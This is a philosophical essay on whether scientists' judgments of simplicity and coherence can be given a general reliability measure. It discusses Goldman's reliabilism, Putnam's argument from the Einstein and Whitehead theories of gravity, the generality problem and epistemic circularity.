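# Whether Judgments of Coherence and Simplicity Can Be Captured by General Reliability Measures

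## What reliability, simplicity and coherence mean here

When two theories fit the same observations, scientists tend to prefer the one that is simpler, whose parts fit together better, or that seems more reasonable given what else they know. Qualities like these, which count in favour of believing a theory, are called *epistemic values*. Philosophers disagree about what justifies relying on these values. *Naturalistic epistemology* studies knowledge and justification as part of, or continuous with, empirical science. Many of its practitioners hold that a preference for simple theories is worth having only if it tends to lead people to true ones, and that investigators can find out whether it does. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed, holding that judgments of coherence and simplicity are too closely tied to their subject matter for any general measure of reliability to capture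 them.

The rivalry between the Ptolemaic and Copernican models of the solar system is a standard case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Epistemology*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn counted it among the disputes that the available data can be too ambiguous to settle. Galileo, comparing the two models in 1632, appealed to simplicity and wrote that nature "does not multiply things unnecessarily". To test whether the simpler of two models has usually been right, someone would have to collect old disputes, mark which side was simpler in each, and count how often that side proved correct. They would also have to define "simpler" and decide whether simplicity's good record in astronomy would be evidence of its reliability in chemistry.

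### Simplicity, coherence and reasonableness

*Simplicity* covers several qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns what the theory requires to exist. Parsimony usually means few *kinds* of thing. Materialism about the mind is more parsimonious than Descartes' dualism because it requires only physical things, not both physical and mental ones. But one can also count individuals. An account of an orbit that requires one unseen moon is more parsimonious than an account that requires six, although both require only moons. Statisticians often count adjustable parameters, the numbers in a theory that are set by fitting it to data. A straight line has two of these and a parabola has three. Others measure the length of the theory's shortest description.

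A theory can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. Astronomers who postulated Neptune before anyone had seen it added an object to the solar system, which let them explain disturbances in other planets' orbits without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. They gave up some parsimony for elegance, though only if parsimony is measured by the number of objects, since one more planet is not a new kind of thing. So anyone who reports that "the simpler theory won" still has to specify in what way it was simpler.

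Parsimony has at least one exact test, based on an idea of the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory is *ontologically committed* to things of some sort if it entails that they exist. One theory is more parsimonious than another if the second has all of the first's commitments and at least one more. The test works well when a theory includes an entity that explains nothing, because removing that entity leaves a rival that is more parsimonious and no worse in any other respect. Such cases are probably rare. More often, each theory is committed to something that its rival is not, and the comparison depends on how people divide the world into kinds. For instance, it is not obvious whether a newly discovered particle made of familiar smaller particles is a new kind of thing.

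A scientist who prefers the simpler theory may believe it, or may only adopt it as a working theory because it is easier to calculate with. Simplicity is an epistemic value only in the first case. According to McAllister, most commentators treat simplicity either as a sign that a theory will predict well or as a purely aesthetic quality, whereas scientists in practice apply criteria of both sorts. If he is right, a historian who counted every time scientists praised a theory as simple would mix judgments about truth with judgments about taste.

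*Coherence* is the degree to which claims support or fit one another, which takes more than not contradicting. "The street is wet", "it rained in the night" and "the neighbour's umbrella is dripping in the hall" cohere because each makes the others easier to believe. "The street is wet", "copper conducts electricity" and "Lincoln was born in 1809" are consistent but don't support one another. The coherence theory of justification holds that a person's beliefs are justified because they are "interdependent and mutually supporting" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilism*). One can value coherence in a scientific theory without accepting that account of justification.

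*Reasonableness*, the broadest of the three, is the overall judgment that a hypothesis or inference deserves to be taken seriously, given everything known. Suppose that a thermometer in a sealed freezer shows 60 degrees for one minute and then returns to normal. The sensor may have failed, or the freezer may really have heated up to 60 degrees and cooled again without thawing the food. Both hypotheses fit the reading, but anyone who knows how freezers work will look into the sensor and ignore the other idea. That judgment draws on knowledge of motors, insulation, frozen food and cheap electronics, and it would be hard to list in advance everything that went into it.

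### Goldman's process reliabilism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman made the most influential attempt to tie justification to a record of getting things right. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he wanted to state the conditions under which a belief is justified without using any term that already contains the idea of justification. He compared this to how a utilitarian explains what makes an action right only in terms of the happiness it produces. He therefore excluded terms such as "has good grounds", "knows" and "is probable" in the sense of being well supported. He allowed "believes", "is true", "causes" and "is probable" in the sense of a frequency.

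"Reasonable" is one of the excluded terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that reasonableness needs analysis as much as justification does, so an account that relied on it would not explain much. A follower of Goldman therefore cannot defend a belief in the simpler theory by saying that the theory is more reasonable, and must find a basis for that judgment that can be described in permitted terms.

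Goldman developed the view now known as *process reliabilism* by asking why other principles of justification fail. One such principle was that a belief is justified if the believer is unable to doubt it. Goldman replied with the case of someone so dazzled by the Presidency during the Watergate affair that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon, though his belief was unjustified. Goldman argued that such principles fail because they ignore what caused the belief. Unjustified beliefs come from processes that often produce false beliefs, such as wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs, and most of those are true. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A more reliable process also makes a belief more justified, so a person who had a good look at a mountain goat from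 30 yards is more justified in believing that it was there than a person who glimpsed it far away.

The measure of reliability needs adjusting for reasoning, because even excellent reasoning can yield falsehoods when it starts from false premises. Goldman required such processes only to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that a sufficient proportion of the beliefs they produce are true when the beliefs they start from are true. A conclusion reached by such a process is justified if the starting beliefs were justified too. A preference for simple theories may need a similar adjustment. If scientists are choosing among four theories and all four are false, no principle of choice will lead them to a true one, so a fair test of the preference might count only disputes in which one of the theories was true.

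Goldman revised the theory in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). According to Alston's *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, the book holds that a belief is justified when a right system of rules permits it. Goldman considered several criteria for a right system, including coherence, explanation and biological survival, and settled on the ratio of true to false beliefs that the permitted processes produce. Coherence can still matter, but only indirectly. A rule that lets people believe whatever coheres with their other beliefs is a good rule if people who follow it mostly end up with true beliefs.

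The paper had left vague whether reliability depends on how often a process actually succeeds or on how often it would succeed in other circumstances. Goldman also settled this in the book, where he measured reliability across "normal worlds", possible situations that match people's general beliefs about the actual world.

The theory is naturalistic in two ways. It explains justification, an evaluative notion, in terms of beliefs, causes and frequencies, which the sciences can study, and it gives scientists a role in epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* describes the method of the 1986 book as having two stages. Philosophers first analyse the concept of justification and find that reliability is central to it. Psychologists and cognitive scientists then help to establish which processes people have and how reliable those processes are. Goldman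 called his position "moderate naturalism", in contrast with Quine's more radical proposal to treat epistemology as a chapter of psychology.

### Reliability as a ratio

*Reliability* here means the proportion of true beliefs, or correct answers, that a method produces in a stated range of cases. Suppose historians have collected 100 old disputes in which later evidence showed which theory was right. If the method "choose the theory with fewer adjustable parameters" picks the correct theory in 90 of them, its reliability is 0.9.

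Now suppose that 60 of the disputes come from physics and 40 from biology, and that the method was right in all 60 of the physics cases and in 30 of the 40 biology cases. Its reliability is 1.0 in physics and 0.75 in biology. The overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by each subject's share of the cases:

0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9

The weights depend on which disputes the historians happened to collect, not on how good the method is. If they had collected 20 cases from physics and 80 from biology, the method would score 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, even though it did as well in each subject as before.

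All of these figures are correct, so a biologist deciding whether to trust the method must choose which to use. If she requires a reliability of at least 0.85, the method meets that threshold on the original collection as a whole but does not on the biology cases. Goldman noted in 1979 that a process's reliability depends partly on how broadly one describes it, and that a process described so narrowly that it occurs only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The set of cases used to calculate reliability is the *reference class*, and the choice of reference class is central to Putnam's argument.

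Goldman had no full solution at that point, but he suggested that the relevant processes might be *content-neutral*, meaning that they accept beliefs about anything as inputs. This requirement would exclude his example of believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, that process would never fail, but Goldman did not think the resulting beliefs would be justified. The requirement would also seem to exclude "prefer the simpler theory when the subject is physics". That would leave only the general preference for simplicity, with a score, such as 0.9 or 0.8, that depends on the mixture of cases.

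### Three separate claims

It is easy to slide from "simplicity is a good guide" to "simplicity has a formula with a known success rate". At least three claims lie between the two:

- Formalisation: someone can state the standard as a rule that people can apply without further judgment.
- Reliability: the standard has authority because of how often it leads to truth.
- Generality: one measure of the standard serves every subject.

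Goldman's theory shows that a process can be reliable without being formalised. He denied that a person with a justified belief must be able to say what justifies it. An expert bird-watcher may be unable to explain how she recognises a flycatcher at a glance, but a companion can still count how often she is right. Alston complained that Goldman never described a permissible process of inference in any detail, but then argued that the description was unnecessary, because all that matters is that the process regularly produces true beliefs from true beliefs.

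The reverse combination is also possible. An engineer may rank equations by their number of parameters because those with fewer are quicker to compute. A machine could apply her rule, and she claims nothing about truth.

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne accepts something close to generality but rejects the reliability claim. He holds that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis on any subject is more likely to be true than any of its rivals. He calls this an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle", which means that people can know it without consulting experience, so on his view simplicity's authority does not come from a count of past successes.

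Others judge simplicity by its results and doubt that the results are the same in every field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor (the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity) useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". Someone who agrees with Crick could still accept formalisation subject by subject, for example by counting parameters in physics and using a quite different rule in biology.

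A reliability measure can be general in a stronger or weaker sense, as one of Alston's disagreements with Goldman shows. Goldman had tentatively proposed an absolute standard of more than half true beliefs, and he seemed to have in mind a single minimum for all processes. Alston thought this unreasonable. People do not expect memories of early childhood to be right as often as sightings of things directly in front of them in good light, yet some memories of childhood are surely justified. The same holds for careful inferences about another person's motives, which are wrong far more often than ordinary perception. Alston kept the ratio of true beliefs as the measure for every process but let the required ratio vary, above some absolute minimum, according to what experience has taught people to expect from each.

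## Putnam's argument that the reliability of such judgments cannot be measured

Goldman and Alston disagreed about how high the ratio of true beliefs has to be, but both assumed that every process has such a ratio. Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, denied this for the judgments by which scientists choose between theories. His book attacks the view that facts are objective and values subjective. He argues that scientists cannot establish facts without relying on epistemic values, and that these are values in the full sense, open to the same sceptical arguments as ethical ones. For example, some philosophers find moral goodness suspect because people have no sense organ for detecting it, but people also have none for detecting simplicity.

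The last chapter reviews several attempts to explain scientific method without such judgments. Rudolf Carnap looked for a formal procedure for choosing theories, and Karl Popper hoped a simple rule of testing would be enough. Putnam thought that both attempts had failed and that Goldman's reliabilism had become the most common alternative.

### Einstein's two methods

Putnam takes reliabilism about science to require a method with a high probability of leading people to true hypotheses. He leaves aside other philosophers' objections and asks which method Einstein used when he accepted his own theories of relativity.

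Putnam says that Einstein reached special relativity by criticising the notion of simultaneity. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how observers could establish this, and concluded that two observers in relative motion can disagree without either being wrong. He reached general relativity by seeking the simplest theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity within any very small region of space and time. According to Putnam, the physicists who accepted the two theories also found these considerations compelling.

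Putnam has two objections to treating these as reliable methods. One is that they are specific to their topic. Hardly any theories have come from a critique of simultaneity, and hardly any are candidates for the simplest theory of gravity compatible with special relativity. A probability of success needs a reference class, and Putnam thinks this one is so small that it makes no sense to speak of probabilities.

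The other objection is that nobody can use these methods without making judgments of reasonableness. Einstein, for instance, had to judge that special relativity was secure enough to constrain any theory of gravity. Putnam holds that such judgments "simply do not fall into classes to which we are able to assign probabilities". He concludes that nobody has offered even a serious sketch of how to reduce judgments of reasonableness to non-normative statements, which describe such things as beliefs, causes and frequencies without evaluating them.

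The objections are independent. If physicists produced thousands of theories of gravity, there would be plenty of cases to count, but each theory would still depend on somebody's sense of what was reasonable. Putnam says very little to support either objection and refers readers to an older dispute.

### Nagel's objection to Reichenbach

The older dispute is between two philosophers of science, Ernest Nagel and Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach wanted to reduce all inductive reasoning to one rule, the *straight rule*. If *m* of *n* observed As are Bs, the rule is to infer that about *m*/*n* of all As are Bs. Someone who has seen 40 swans, 30 of them white, infers that about three quarters of all swans are white. Reichenbach proposed extending the rule to scientific theories by putting whole theories into reference classes and counting the successes in each class. Putnam describes this approach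 as an early form of reliabilism and credits Nagel with showing in 1939 that it was utterly unrealistic.

A zoologist can tell which birds are swans before recording their colour, but nobody has a comparable way of sorting theories. General relativity belongs with theories of gravity, with theories that replaced Newton's, and with theories that one person worked out mostly alone, and the share of successes probably differs between these classes. It is also unclear what counts as a success. Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false but accurate enough for most purposes, and the share changes depending on whether it is counted as a success.

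Putnam adds that even a consistent version of the straight rule would lead to the right frequency only in the long run. He says physicists could not use it to choose a hypothesis now.

Nagel's objection does not automatically apply to Goldman. Reichenbach counted theories, whereas Goldman counts the beliefs a process produces. A process such as vision produces thousands of beliefs a day. Putnam's argument therefore also requires that the processes behind scientific theories be about as rare and as hard to sort as the theories themselves.

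### Whitehead's theory of gravity

Putnam's argument also depends on the premise that scientists use their epistemic values to choose between theories, rather than just waiting for data. His main example is a theory of gravity that the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. According to Putnam, it agreed with Einstein's theory about how gravity bends light, the orbit of Mercury and the exact orbit of the Moon. Yet physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them.

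*On the multiple deaths of Whitehead's theory of gravity* (Gibbons and Will, 2008) explains why Whitehead's theory and general relativity were so hard to separate. In 1922 the astronomer Arthur Eddington noticed that the Schwarzschild solution, which describes gravity around a single spherical mass, is an exact solution of both theories. The classic tests of general relativity mostly concern the motion of light and planets near the Sun, so both theories pass them.

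The theories differ in other situations. In Whitehead's theory, a distant mass *M* changes the strength of gravity that people measure on Earth:

G_eff = G × [1 + 2GM/(rc²) + (GM/(rc²)) × cos²θ]

Here G is Newton's constant, c is the speed of light, r is the distance to the mass, and θ is the angle between the direction of the mass and the local vertical. As the Earth turns, θ changes, so gravity at any given place should rise and fall slightly. This would cause extra tides in the solid Earth, which sensitive instruments would register. Clifford Will pointed out in 1971 that there was no sign of them.

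Some of Whitehead's defenders replied that the effects of matter spread around the universe might cancel out. Gibbons and Will therefore repeated the calculation with a model of the galaxy that included dark matter, and the predicted effect was still at least 100 times larger than measurements allow. They also describe four other tests that the theory fails. In one, which uses data from a pulsar and another star orbiting each other, the theory is wrong by a factor of a million.

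Putnam's dates are roughly right. Will's refutation came 49 years after Whitehead published, but physicists had noticed differences between the theories sooner. Papers from 1952 and 1954 showed that Whitehead's theory gives a different field for bodies of finite size, and by 1964 it was clear that the difference was measurable in principle. Putnam was wrong about the Moon, at least by modern standards of precision. Whitehead's theory implies a disturbance in the Moon's motion 400 times larger than laser measurements of its distance permit.

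It is less certain that physicists weighed the two theories and found Einstein's more reasonable. *Aesthetic Comparison of Einstein's and Whitehead's Theories of Gravity* (Desmet, 2016) argues that British physicists in the early 1920s rejected Whitehead's theory partly on aesthetic grounds, which supports Putnam if the aesthetic preference was also a judgment about truth. But *Whitehead's Theory of Gravitation in Its Historical Context* (Desmet, 2011) says that the theory came "out of season" and never played a significant role in physics. Many physicists may have ignored it without comparing it with Einstein's.

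The acceptance of general relativity may be the better example. Popper treated the famous eclipse observations as a decisive test of the theory. Putnam points out that the photographs were poor and gave four sets of results. Depending on the set, the measured bending of starlight was the amount Einstein predicted, the Newtonian amount or twice Einstein's amount. Solid confirmation came only in the 1960s, long after most physicists had accepted the theory.

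This case gives a reliabilist some support. Physicists chose Einstein's theory over Whitehead's without decisive data, and later observations showed that they had chosen correctly, so the choice could be checked. But it is hard to say which method of choosing deserves the credit. Counting adjustable parameters could not have decided between the theories, because neither has any. Einstein's theory is simpler in that it does without the fixed background of space and time that Whitehead's requires. But someone could reasonably call Whitehead's theory simpler because its relations of space and time are known in advance, whereas in Einstein's one has to solve the equations to find them.

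### The infallible guru

Putnam had already attacked reliabilism on different grounds twenty years earlier. In *Why reason can't be naturalized*, Putnam (1982) objected that someone who believed everything a guru said would be using a perfectly reliable method if the guru happened to be infallible, but the beliefs would not be reasonable if the follower had no good reason to trust the guru. This objection grants that the method has a measurable reliability but denies that reliability is enough, whereas the 2002 argument denies that judgments of coherence and simplicity have a reliability that can be measured.

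Goldman suggested earlier that the relevant processes must be content-neutral. This requirement excluded the infallible Pope, and it excludes the guru too. But it also rules out the method "Seek the simplest theory of gravity compatible with special relativity," which applies only to gravity. A reliabilist who uses the requirement to exclude the guru therefore cannot defend Einstein by the success of that method, and has to find a more general process that Einstein was also using, of which there are a great many.

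### The generality problem

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) illustrates the choice with a woman called Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain that lead to her belief happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a *type* of process can be reliable, and her process belongs to indefinitely many types, including forming a belief by sight, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). The *generality problem* is that these types vary widely in reliability, so reliabilism has no implications about Smith until someone specifies which type is relevant.

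Choosing a suitable type for each belief does not help if we have already decided whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman compare this to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist identifies the suitable type by looking at the winners. They require a general principle for choosing types that gives plausible verdicts without bringing in evaluations of evidence under another name.

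Broad types of process fail because they group justified beliefs with unjustified ones. A hasty glance can establish that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Very narrow types fail too. Processes with exactly the same psychological causes will normally all lead to the same belief. If that belief is a mathematical truth, a type that includes only those processes is perfectly reliable, even if the person was guessing.

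A theory of gravity raises the same problem, because general relativity is either true every time someone comes to believe it or false every time. A process that leads only to general relativity therefore has a reliability of 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false, so calling the process reliable adds nothing to calling the theory true.

A related problem is that a person's reliability depends on which surroundings are counted. In a well-known example, a driver sees a real barn in a county where almost everything else that looks like a barn is a painted front. The American philosopher Robert Brandom nested the county inside larger regions. Suppose that 1% of the apparent barns in the county are real, compared with 95% in the state around it and 20% in the country as a whole. The driver's habit of taking anything that looks like a barn to be one is then unreliable in the county, reliable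 in the state and unreliable in the country. He is in all three, and no fact about his eyes or the barn in front of him determines which region should be used to measure his reliability.

Putnam complained that the class contained too few cases. These examples raise a further difficulty, which is that there are too many classes. A reliabilist faces both difficulties with general relativity. A class narrow enough to describe what Einstein did has almost no other members, and there are many ways to broaden it, each with its own success rate.

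### Reliability as a tendency

Putnam's objection about small classes is most damaging if reliability is a frequency, meaning how often a process actually succeeds. A reliabilist can instead treat it as a *propensity*, a tendency that a process has even if it operates only once. If a coin is tossed once and then melted down, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, but it may still have had an even chance of landing heads. Conee and Feldman borrow a definition of this sort from Alston, on which a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it *would* produce, across the many kinds of situation that people ordinarily meet, are true.

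A shortage of actual cases therefore does not by itself rule out measuring reliability, but one still has to say which situations to consider. For the coin, these are tosses with slightly different speeds and heights. For Einstein's method, one could vary who is doing the physics and when, but the law of gravity would be the same every time, so a method that always led to the same theory would again score 1 or 0. One could instead vary the law of gravity itself, but that would require knowing how much weight to give each possible law, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle this.

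Conee and Feldman note that treating reliability as a propensity does not solve the generality problem either, because one still has to specify the process that has the propensity. It also does not affect Putnam's point about judgments of reasonableness.

A reliabilist could accept that nobody can measure the propensity. On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer doesn't know how reliable the process was, so Einstein may still have been justified. I think this reply is consistent, and it shows that Putnam needs more than the difficulty of measurement to refute Goldman. But it doesn't help a scientist who wants to know whether to trust simplicity.

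### Broader methods

Another reply is that Putnam described Einstein's methods too narrowly. Physicists have often looked for the simplest theory compatible with what they already know. Historians could count how many of these searches succeeded, so the class would no longer be too small for measuring reliability.

These searches probably do not all use the same method. The astronomers who postulated Neptune kept the laws of gravity and added a planet. Astronomers did the same to explain the anomalies in Mercury's orbit, but the planet they postulated, Vulcan, turned out not to exist. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit by changing the laws. A historian has to decide whether to count these as one method with a mixed record or as two methods.

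Broadening the method does less to answer Putnam's point about reasonableness. "Accept the theory that is most reasonable given the evidence" would cover many cases, but "reasonable" is one of the terms Goldman excluded. Conee and Feldman describe a mock version of reliabilism with only two processes, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence. It might give the right verdicts, but only because someone has already judged whether the evidence is adequate.

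The rule "Accept the theory that *seems* most reasonable to you" avoids this problem because it describes a psychological process and does not imply that the theory really is reasonable. A historian could count how often the theories that seemed most reasonable to physicists went on to pass decisive tests, just as people can count how often a bird-watcher is right without knowing how she identifies birds. If Putnam meant that nobody can make such a count, he was wrong.

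However, the score depends on whose judgments the historian includes. Cranks also find their own theories reasonable. Putnam quotes a letter in which the scientist Jacob Bronowski teased Popper about the number of crazy theories that crossed his desk. A success rate that included cranks would be very low and would be a poor measure of Einstein's reliability. "Physicists with good judgment" is a better class, but deciding who belongs to it requires evaluating their judgment. "Physicists with university posts" avoids that problem, but someone has to explain why that class is the relevant one. So Putnam's claim that judgments of reasonableness fall into no measurable classes is false, but he can retreat to the claim that choosing among the classes requires such a judgment.

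### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

Conee and Feldman doubted that psychology could identify one relevant type of process for each belief. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, argues that it can, with one addition. According to Lyons, when psychologists investigate whether two tasks involve the same process, they are usually asking whether the tasks involve the same *algorithm*, a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. For example, remembering the product of 7 and 8 and adding up eight sevens are different algorithms that give the same answer.

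Algorithms alone are too coarse to distinguish types of process, since a drunk person may follow the same algorithm as a sober one and make more mistakes. Lyons therefore adds *parameters*, general psychological variables such as mood and attention that systematically affect processing. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithm and all the parameter values are the same.

With types this narrow, each belief could easily end up with its own type. Lyons has two restrictions to prevent this, so that a difference in subject matter alone does not make a different process. Under the first, recognising dogs and recognising cats involve the same algorithm if no brain injury could destroy the mechanism for one and spare the other. Under the second, a variable is a parameter only if there are psychological laws about its effects. There are presumably no such laws about seeing cows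 on a Tuesday in Cambridge, so the day and the place do not matter.

Putnam's claim that Einstein's methods were specific to their topic faces a serious challenge. Einstein was thinking about gravity, but that does not show that his way of thinking worked only for gravity. If he used the same algorithm on problems about heat or light, those cases also belong in the reference class for measuring its reliability.

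Lyons's account can even include something like coherence. When he describes how a television viewer comes to believe what a presenter says, one of his parameters is how well the claim fits the viewer's existing beliefs. A psychologist could study how this fit affects accuracy without deciding whether the viewer was reasonable.

Nobody knows which algorithms scientists use to choose theories. Lyons draws his examples from better-understood abilities, such as navigating, recognising faces and reading words aloud, and says that applying the account will take much empirical work. Putnam was sceptical that such work would help. He wrote in a note that even if the brain judges reasonableness by an unconscious algorithm, it is unclear why an account of the brain should divide people's arguments into the "methods" that reliabilists need.

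Long pieces of reasoning raise a further problem. Lyons's rule includes every process that contributed to a belief, with all the parameter values. Einstein worked on general relativity for years, and that exact combination of processes has probably occurred only once. If a reliabilist instead scores each step separately, and an argument has 20 steps, each with a reliability of 0.95 and independent errors, the chance that every step is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Physicists do better by checking whether the steps fit with one another and with other results, so they rely on coherence again.

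Lyons also deliberately sets aside the question of which surroundings to measure reliability in. His account may settle which process the driver uses when he looks at the barn, but not whether to measure that process's reliability across the county, the state or the country.

### Bishop's claim that everyone faces the problem

The remaining reply is that reliabilism's critics have the same problem. In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop (2009) describes Sandra, a doctor who has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree with at most three questions, about the patient's lowest blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the heart is beating too fast. Sandra knows the tree is more reliable than doctors. It classifies the patient as low risk, and she believes it.

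Almost everyone would agree that her belief is justified because she knows how reliable the tree is. But the process that led to her belief also belongs to many other types, some of them unreliable. Any theory that says she is justified has to explain why the tree's record is the one that matters.

The explanation cannot just be that Sandra chose a type with a good record. Bishop's next character, Paula, balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she forms between noon and five are true. Paula's type has an even better record than Sandra's, but her optimistic beliefs are plainly unjustified. Bishop concludes that every plausible theory of justification needs a principle for choosing types, so reliabilism's lack of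 one is no reason to prefer a rival theory.

Some of reliabilism's critics disagree with Bishop. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee replies that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories. In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) argues that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence, faces no parallel difficulty. An evidentialist might point out that Paula has plenty of evidence that daydreams are less accurate than sums. Bishop would presumably ask why "daydreams" is the right category.

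Even if Bishop is right, this weakens Putnam's argument less than one might expect, because Putnam was not trying to explain justification without evaluative terms. He can say that Sandra's choice of reference class is reasonable and Paula's is not, whereas Goldman has to explain the difference without using the word "reasonable". The two cases also support Putnam on one point, since they suggest that people must judge which success rate is relevant before they can use one well.

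But Putnam does not explain what makes one choice of class more reasonable than another. Bishop complains that philosophers who answer his problem by appealing to an unstated principle enjoy "all the advantages of theft over honest toil", a phrase he takes from Bertrand Russell. The charge does not quite apply to Putnam, since he does not promise a principle. But he relies on judgments that he cannot explain, and if Paula insisted that her choice of class was reasonable, he would have no rule to show her that it was not.

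## Whether the standards can be tested without relying on them

Even if everyone agreed on which past disputes to count, historians would still have to decide which theory won each one before they could calculate how often the simpler theory won. Putnam argues that they could decide the winners only by using the standards they meant to test.

### Firth's point

Putnam takes the argument from *Epistemic Merit, Intrinsic and Instrumental*, a 1981 paper by the American philosopher Roderick Firth. According to this argument, people can recognise the truth only by using their epistemic values, so they cannot compare a list of simple theories with a separately compiled list of true ones.

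The rivalry between Einstein's and Whitehead's theories of gravity illustrates the difficulty. A historian would score it as a win for Einstein, partly because nobody has detected the extra tides that Whitehead's theory predicts. But a stubborn defender of Whitehead could keep suggesting hidden influences that cancel the tides. Eventually the historian stops listening because the suggestions have become contrived, which means she prefers a simpler explanation.

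She also has to decide which records to trust. Putnam says that scientists need judgments of coherence even to decide which observations, colleagues and memories of their own to rely on. Historians likewise trust a laboratory notebook more if it fits with letters and publications from the same years. Putnam also applies the point to the claim that science has predicted events better than preachers or political parties have. That claim is a complex empirical hypothesis, and people accept it based on records they have already judged trustworthy.

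He concludes that epistemic values have no "external" justification, meaning one that does not already rely on them, but not that people should doubt them. He thinks relying on these values is better than relying on authority, and says that if the justification is circular, "it is still justification enough for most of us".

Circular reasoning can distort a count of how often simpler theories turn out to be right. Suppose that later observations settled 60 out of 100 disputes, 42 of them in favor of the simpler theory. In the other 40, nobody made a decisive observation, and historians declared the simpler theory the winner because it was simpler. The simpler theory's success rate is 82% across all 100 disputes, but only 70% across the 60 that observations settled. A historian can leave out the other 40, but she can't avoid relying on judgments that records are trustworthy, because every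 case depends on one.

Firth's point is more damaging to the standards as a group than to any one of them. Putnam says that simplicity is a bundle of values. A historian could test the preference for fewer adjustable parameters while using the coherence of her documents to establish which theory won, and that would not be obviously circular. But she would need another standard to test her reliance on coherence, and eventually she would run out of standards.

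Consistency may be an exception. In notes on Thomas Kuhn's account of theory choice, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) points out that inconsistent theories cannot be true, and thinks Kuhn should have said so. Nobody needs a track record to see that avoiding such theories helps. But consistency is a much weaker requirement than coherence, and one cannot defend simplicity in the same way, since a complicated theory can be true.

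### A gauge that certifies itself

Alston calls this kind of problem *epistemic circularity*. An epistemically circular argument supports the reliability of a source with premises that a person can justify only by using that source. Unlike a logically circular argument, it does not have its conclusion among its premises. For example, someone might test his eyesight by listing things he seemed to see and noting that each was really there. "My eyesight is reliable" is not on the list, but he used his eyes to check every item.

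Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source is reliable, because on a theory like Goldman's the person need not know this beforehand. But he saw that this doesn't help anyone choose between sources. A fortune-teller who checks her crystal ball by looking into it again can give the same kind of argument. Her argument fails if crystal balls are unreliable, but she can't discover that they are unreliable by repeating it.

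The philosopher Jonathan Vogel used a similar case to object to reliabilism. A driver has a petrol gauge that works well, though she has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and, trusting it, believes that the tank is full. She concludes from these two beliefs that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this on a hundred days, she has a hundred successes and no failures, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

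Each step uses a process that a reliabilist seems bound to accept: reading a dial, trusting a gauge that works, making a simple deduction, and generalising from many cases. Yet the driver has not tested the gauge, because she would have given it 100 out of 100 even if it had been stuck on "full". Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*, and Vogel argued that a theory of knowledge that permits it must be wrong. A reliabilist could add a rule that a test counts only if the gauge could have failed it. That seems sensible, but the reliabilist then has to explain in terms of reliability why this rule makes for a good test.

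A historian who automatically declared the simpler theory the winner would be using the standard of simplicity to test itself. In most real disputes the simpler theory doesn't win automatically, and sometimes it loses. Astronomers long expected the planets to move in circles, but Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse. Astronomers may have accepted the ellipse because it was simpler than a circle with many small corrections, but a plain circle would not have fit the observations, however much they valued simplicity. So a historian who counts how often simpler theories win can find that a particular standard of simplicity is unreliable, even though she relies on similar standards to make the count.

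### Norms as a technology

Many naturalists agree with Putnam that there is no external justification. Quine, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called Descartes' search for certain foundations "a lost cause". He often compared science to a ship that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, an image he took from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on. Similarly, people can use some parts of science to examine others, including its methods.

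Putnam thinks that Quine avoided the question of which theories people *ought* to accept. He takes Quine's proposal to "settle for psychology" to mean that philosophers should abandon epistemology. But Quine later described normative epistemology as a branch of engineering, the technology of truth-seeking, which suggests otherwise. An engineer who says "use a thicker cable" is giving advice based on facts about cables and the client's wish for a bridge that stays up. "Prefer the simpler theory" could be advice of the same kind.

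The American philosopher Larry Laudan developed this idea further. He held that every rule of method has an unstated goal. "Prefer theories with few adjustable parameters" might be short for "If you want theories that predict well, prefer those with few adjustable parameters." Historians can then check whether scientists who followed the rule made better predictions than scientists who followed a different one. Laudan did not think truth was a suitable goal, because people cannot tell when they have reached it. Using a goal such as prediction instead partly answers Firth, since it is much easier to check whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day than whether a theory of gravity is true.

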